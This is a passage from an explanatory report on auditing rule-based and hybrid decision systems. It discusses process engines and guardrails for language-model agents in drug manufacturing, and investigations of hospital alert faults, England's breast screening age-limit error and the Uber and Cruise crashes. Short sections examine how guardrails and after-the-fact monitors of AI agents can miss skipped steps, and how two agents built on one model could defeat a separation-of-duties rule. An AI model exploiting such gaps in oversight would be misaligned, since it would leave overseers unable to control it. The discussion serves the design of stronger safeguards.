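These texts require records, documentation and a workable role for people. None requires a symbolic component, and the developer chooses the method. Abou Ali and Dornaika argue that governance should depend on a system's architecture, because full explainability may be technically impossible for a neural agent. The law mostly avoids this problem by not requiring full explainability.

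### Why guardrails may not be enough in a drug factory

A factory can have reasons to build rules into an agent even if the law does not require it. Rombach and colleagues argue that in pharmaceutical manufacturing, guardrails around a language model are necessary but not sufficient.

Their example is the handling of a deviation, such as a contaminated raw material. Staff record the problem, classify its severity and contain it. They then look for the root cause, propose a correction, have it approved, carry it out and verify that it worked before they can close the case. The person who investigates is not allowed to approve the correction. Manufacturers already maintain formal diagrams of this process, written procedures and approved vocabularies, so much of the symbolic knowledge exists before anyone builds an agent.

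In many agents, this process is only described in the prompt, and guardrails check for violations. Rombach and colleagues object that guardrails catch violations without making them structurally impossible, and that inspectors can count a violation against the manufacturer even if software detects it. They propose "compliance-by-construction", in which a process engine, ordinary software that runs the formal diagram, determines which steps are available when. The language model does the work within a step, such as reading laboratory reports, but cannot choose a step that the diagram does not allow. Guardrails still check the content of its work.

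The objection applies to monitors that examine an action afterwards, but not to guardrails that intercept tool calls. The difference between such a guardrail and a process engine is partly where engineers write the rule.

The argument is stronger for steps that an agent skips. A guardrail that checks tool calls has nothing to check if the agent never makes the call. Suppose a deviation is critical and the factory must notify the regulator. A guardrail can reject a badly written notice, but it will not react if the agent never writes one. A process engine keeps the case open and lists the notice as outstanding. In a hospital, the same design could keep an antibiotic order open until someone reviews it against the laboratory culture two days later.

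Companies have used process engines for decades. Rombach and colleagues say that language models are what is new. Older systems gave each step either to a person whose judgement the company trusted or to a script whose output was easy to verify, while a language model is neither trusted nor easy to verify.

They therefore want the engine to take the model's uncertainty into account, and suggest conformal prediction as a method. Developers run the model on past cases with known answers and use its errors to set a threshold. For each new case, the method returns a set of possible labels *C*(*x*) instead of a single answer, such that

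P(*y* ∈ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − α,

where *y* is the correct label and α is the error rate that the developers accept. With α = 0.05, the set contains the correct label in at least 95% of cases on average. If the set is {major}, the process can continue. If it is {major, critical}, a person decides. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, so it is least reliable for a kind of fault that the factory has never seen.

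Rombach and colleagues present a research agenda but do not report a test of the complete design. Some rules would also need rethinking for agents, such as a rule that whoever investigates a deviation cannot approve the correction. If two agents filled these roles, a process engine would accept the approval because their names differ, but both might run on the same language model and make the same mistake. To preserve the rule's purpose, the factory would have to require approval by a person or at least a different model.

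## What investigators could reconstruct after failures

Regulators require records largely so that investigators can work out what went wrong after an accident. Investigators have done this for several systems that made decisions through coded rules, in hospitals, in a national screening programme and on the road. None of these systems was a language-model agent, but the investigations show how much a written rule helps investigators looking for a cause.

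### Alerts that stop appearing

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It failed in 2009, and the hospital noticed and fixed the fault only in February 2013, according to ThinkReliability, a company that analyses such failures. The hospital had changed the drug's code in its drug dictionary, but the alert's rule still used the old code.

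The other three faults came from a new code for a laboratory test, an accidental change to an alert's logic, and a programming error in the underlying software.

The antibiotic agent's guardrail could fail in the same way. Suppose an upgrade gives penicillin allergies a new code in patients' charts, while the drug list keeps the old one. The guardrail finds an entry in the patient's allergy list, so the rule about missing data does not apply. It compares the two codes, finds no match and allows amoxicillin. The log then records that the order passed the allergy rule.

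An engineer who suspects such a fault can easily trace it by comparing the rule with the code list. Noticing the fault is much harder, because an alert that fails to appear leaves no entry in the log. Wright and colleagues found this kind of failure particularly difficult to detect.

They also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of these, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year, as Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* reports. Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* gives the causes they named:

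| Cause | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Upgrade of the health record software | 62% |
| Change to codes or data fields | 62% |
| Rule switched on or off by accident | 41% |
| Upgrade of another clinical system | 34% |
| Database corruption or another system fault | 24% |

The survey was small and could count only malfunctions that someone had found. A larger follow-up, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found similar patterns across organisations and record systems.

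Hospitals can look for silent failures by counting how often each alert appears. If an alert normally appears 40 times a week, a week without it almost certainly means a fault. If it averages two appearances a week, about 14% of weeks would have none by chance, so the hospital would need about three weeks without the alert to be reasonably sure.

A quicker method is to create a fictitious patient with a penicillin allergy and try every night to order them amoxicillin. Because the rule is deterministic, a single missing alert proves that something has changed. Testing a language model this way would take many runs.

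### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Unlike a guardrail that blocks an order, most hospital alerts let a doctor override them by dismissing the warning and continuing. Doctors in many hospitals override most of the drug alerts they see, often for good reasons.

Suppose a penicillin alert appears 100 times a week, and in 95 cases the recorded "allergy" was only an upset stomach. A doctor who has learned to dismiss the alert will probably also dismiss some of the five that matter. This is called alert fatigue, and better records do not prevent it. Even if the log of a harmful override includes the rule, the allergy entry, the time and the doctor's name, an investigator can use it to prove only that the warning appeared, not that the doctor read it. An investigator who looks only at that entry will also miss the 95 unnecessary alerts that made the mistake likely.

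Malfunctions add to the unnecessary alerts. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. Some produced false alerts, and others suppressed necessary ones. A common cause was a list that included routes by which a drug does not reach the whole body. With such a list, a rule might treat antibiotic eye drops as if the patient had swallowed them.

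Clinicians can see false alerts and complain about them. A sudden rise in overrides after an upgrade would be a useful warning of a fault, but a rule that has stopped working produces no alerts to override.

*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, lists these systems' effects on clinicians, patient outcomes and costs among the things that remain unknown.

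### The age limit for breast screening in England

In 2018, English health officials found that a rule in their software did not match a sentence in a policy document, and then disagreed about which was wrong.

On 2 May that year, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a computer failure had kept older women from receiving their final invitation to breast screening. He said as many as 450,000 women could have been affected. By 4 June the figure had fallen to 195,565, and officials eventually offered about 122,000 women an extra screening.

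The programme invites women aged roughly 50 to 70 every three years, usually when a mobile unit visits their area. Since the late 1980s, most local services had selected women who would turn 50 to 70 that calendar year. But from November 2013 the national specification required an invitation within 36 months of the previous screening, "until they reach the age of 71".

The two rules gave the same result for most women. They differed, for example, for a woman born in September 1946 whose local unit screened her in March 2014, when she was 67. Her next turn came in March 2017, when she was 70, so the specification entitled her to an invitation. The software left her out because she would turn 71 later that year.

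Officials discovered the mismatch because a computer system introduced in 2016 let them see women's ages at invitation across the whole country. Public Health England, the agency that supported the programme, requested an analysis in October 2017 and received the results in January 2018. The agency first blamed the software for AgeX, a trial that randomly invited some women outside the usual age range.

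The Independent Breast Screening Review (December 2018) found that the computer systems had broadly worked as designed. About 117,000 of the 196,000 women on the June list were there only because of the sentence in the specification. Around half of the women on the list could not have missed a screening under that specification, because officials had counted back to 2009. The review estimated that about 5,000 women had missed invitations over nine years for other reasons, and blamed delays at local units and mistakes in using two awkward computer systems. A quirk in how the trial software calculated ages affected a small number of others.

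Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) also identifies the mismatch as the main cause, but calls the result a system failure affecting over 120,000 women. It attributes more of the failure to the trial software, because the software stopped later safety checks from catching women who were due another invitation. It describes the 2009 start date as partly a precaution.

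The review argues that if the sentence neither changed policy nor gave women a legitimate expectation, there was no incident. It leaves open whether the sentence did either. There is strong evidence that nobody meant to change the policy, since there was no ministerial decision, consultation, software change or instruction to local units. But the specification was public, and an outside auditor would naturally have treated it as the standard. Letters to women, however, told those who would be 70 or over in three years' time not to expect an automatic invitation.

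Engineers could read the selection rule in the code, and a 2009 email exchange showed that officials had approved how the trial software calculated ages. However, none of the three organisations responsible could say who had approved the sentence in the specification, and no complete record showed why it had been added.

The correct explanation was available early. A quality manager for the programme told Public Health England that the software used year of birth, and the trial team said its algorithm matched the way the programme had been set up. The agency relied instead on legal advice based on the specification. The review was published 11 months after the data analysis, and little of that delay was due to the code being hard to read.

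Officials then settled the question by changing the software. It has used women's actual ages since September 2018, according to the University of Oxford, whose researchers run the trial. A ministerial statement of March 2019, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2019), confirmed the upper limit as 70 years and 364 days, the limit given in the sentence that the review considered a mistake.

### The Uber crash of 2018

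Self-driving cars resemble hybrid agents more closely than hospital alerts do, because the cars typically use neural networks to recognise objects and coded rules to determine part of the response.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recorded data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

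| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
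| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never identified that she was crossing. Whenever her label changed, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could not calculate her sideways movement. Instead, it treated an "other" object as stationary and often assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane.

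Another rule applied once the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software waited one second before acting. Uber told investigators that this was to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent this one, so the car sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently, 0.2 seconds before the impact at 39 mph.

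The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each rule mattered, ignoring brake response time. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision and needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits, so a correct prediction then could have saved her.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of collision. Braking immediately within the braking limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph, so the one-second wait by itself made only a modest difference. The limits mattered more, because police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres.

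Volvo, which built the car, simulated the collision with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car's original emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off while it was driving, would have avoided the collision in 17 of them.

Investigators could do all of this analysis because the car had recorded its labels, predictions and planned actions, and because Uber explained the rules behind them. The data show that the perception software kept changing its label for the woman, but not why it took her for a vehicle. The NTSB's report attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. But the report also describes how the software could predict such a crossing for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

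The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, not either rule. Contributing causes included Uber's weak assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators. The operator had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. Investigators learned this from a camera facing the driver's seat, because a trace of the software alone would not have shown it.

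Uber's test cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times before the crash. The full investigation took 20 months. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when its label changes.

### The Cruise collision of 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. The company hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report, with confidential passages removed, with a California regulator. The sequence was as follows:

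1. A Nissan with a human driver hit the woman and threw her into the taxi's lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her.
2. The taxi braked just before impact and hit her at about 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that this collision might have been unavoidable.
3. To determine which side of the taxi had been hit, the software used the last tracked position of the object. The laser sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact.
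4. A rule linked the type of collision to a response. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the recorded side impact triggered a manoeuvre to pull over in the outermost lane.
5. The taxi was already in that lane. Its map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, however, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.
6. After a brief halt, the taxi drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped when a difference between its wheel speeds triggered another safety rule.

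The pull-over rule is sensible when its inputs are true, since a damaged car in moving traffic is dangerous. Here the system applied the rule using a false impact location and a false lane edge. Checking the rule's logic cannot reveal grounding errors of this kind.

The explicit rule also helped Exponent exclude one apparent cause of the dragging, which was that the software had recognised the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently during her fall. The collision rule treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a steadier label would not have changed the response. Investigators could not have reached that conclusion so directly if a single neural network had chosen the manoeuvre.

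Parts of the reconstruction were very fast. By 3:45 the next morning, about six hours after the collision, an engineer had worked out from remote data that the taxi had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman trapped beneath it. By noon, engineers had a chart of its movements. A month after the collision, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) described the fault to the federal safety regulator and announced an update that would have kept the taxi where it was.

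Outsiders learned much less than the company knew. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the company's conduct, but staff kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately. In meetings with regulators that day, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The law firm found no proof that staff meant to deceive anyone. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

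The published engineering report has the same limitation on a smaller scale. Its conclusions are clear, but most of the detailed analysis of the taxi's decisions after the impact is blacked out. Although Cruise had a good trace, the public cannot audit it and must take Exponent's word for how the rule worked.

### Tracing a fault and noticing it

The faults in these cases lasted very different lengths of time before anyone noticed them:

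| Case | How long the fault existed unnoticed | How long it took to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone alert | About three to four years | Fixed in the month it was noticed |
| Age limit for screening | About four years | 11 months |
| Uber's tracking rule | Not known | Up to 20 months |
| Cruise's collision software | Up to two years | About a month |

The times in the last column are not strictly comparable. The NTSB also had to examine Uber's management, the operator and state regulation, and the NTSB's engineers probably understood the tracking rule long before the final report.

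The software often reported no errors. Uber's system recorded no sensor or system failure during the fatal trip. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, in the sense of a component breaking down, that could have contributed to the Cruise collision. The screening software selected exactly the women its code required. A rule engine that applies a bad rule, or a good rule to a false fact, would not normally record an error.

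People noticed these problems through evidence from outside the systems. For the screening programme, they compared a national table of women's ages with the written policy. For the two cars, they noticed after each car struck a person. More detailed traces would have helped engineers afterwards, but would have prompted an earlier look only if someone had been routinely checking them for odd patterns, such as an object whose classification changes from vehicle to bicycle within seconds.

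Routine checks can miss a rare fault. Cruise estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, over which those rates predict between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault in advance. Engineers would have had to look for it deliberately, for example by simulating a person lying low in front of the car.

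Explicit rules make such a search easier. Someone who reads that the software pulls over after a side impact can ask what happens if it misjudges the side. Someone who reads that it discards an object's history can ask what happens when a label keeps changing. These questions are obvious in hindsight, though, and the companies' own engineers had access to the rules but did not act on them.

### A small and selective set of cases

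Investigators choose cases because someone has died, a minister has made an announcement or a fault has come to light. Failures that nobody notices never enter the literature, so people probably find the cause of a failure less often than these cases suggest. The investigators also had unusual resources. The NTSB had Uber's full data and cooperation, and Exponent spent several days with Cruise's engineers and their software. A hospital pharmacist working from an exported log would not have full data or access to the system's engineers.

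The sources also have different interests. The NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates, while Cruise paid for both investigations into its collision, and Public Health England was judging its own response.

The main limitation is the lack of a matched comparison. To measure how much the rules helped, researchers would need similar failures in systems without them, investigated by similar teams with similar access. The natural counterpart would be a language-model agent, or a car in which one neural network turns images directly into steering and braking.

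The two crashes offer only a partial substitute, because each car combined explicit rules with perception software. Investigators could state Uber's tracking rule and Cruise's collision rule in a sentence each, and work out what each had contributed. They could describe the labels and positions the perception software produced more easily than they could explain them. This supports the claim that explicit rules are easier to trace, but only for the part of the decision the rules controlled.

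The earlier experiments on language-model agents don't show how much human investigators could reconstruct from the agents' logs. The automated readers usually missed the decisive step, but they had only the logs, without months to study them or engineers to question. Nobody has tested how much better NTSB investigators would do with the same logs.
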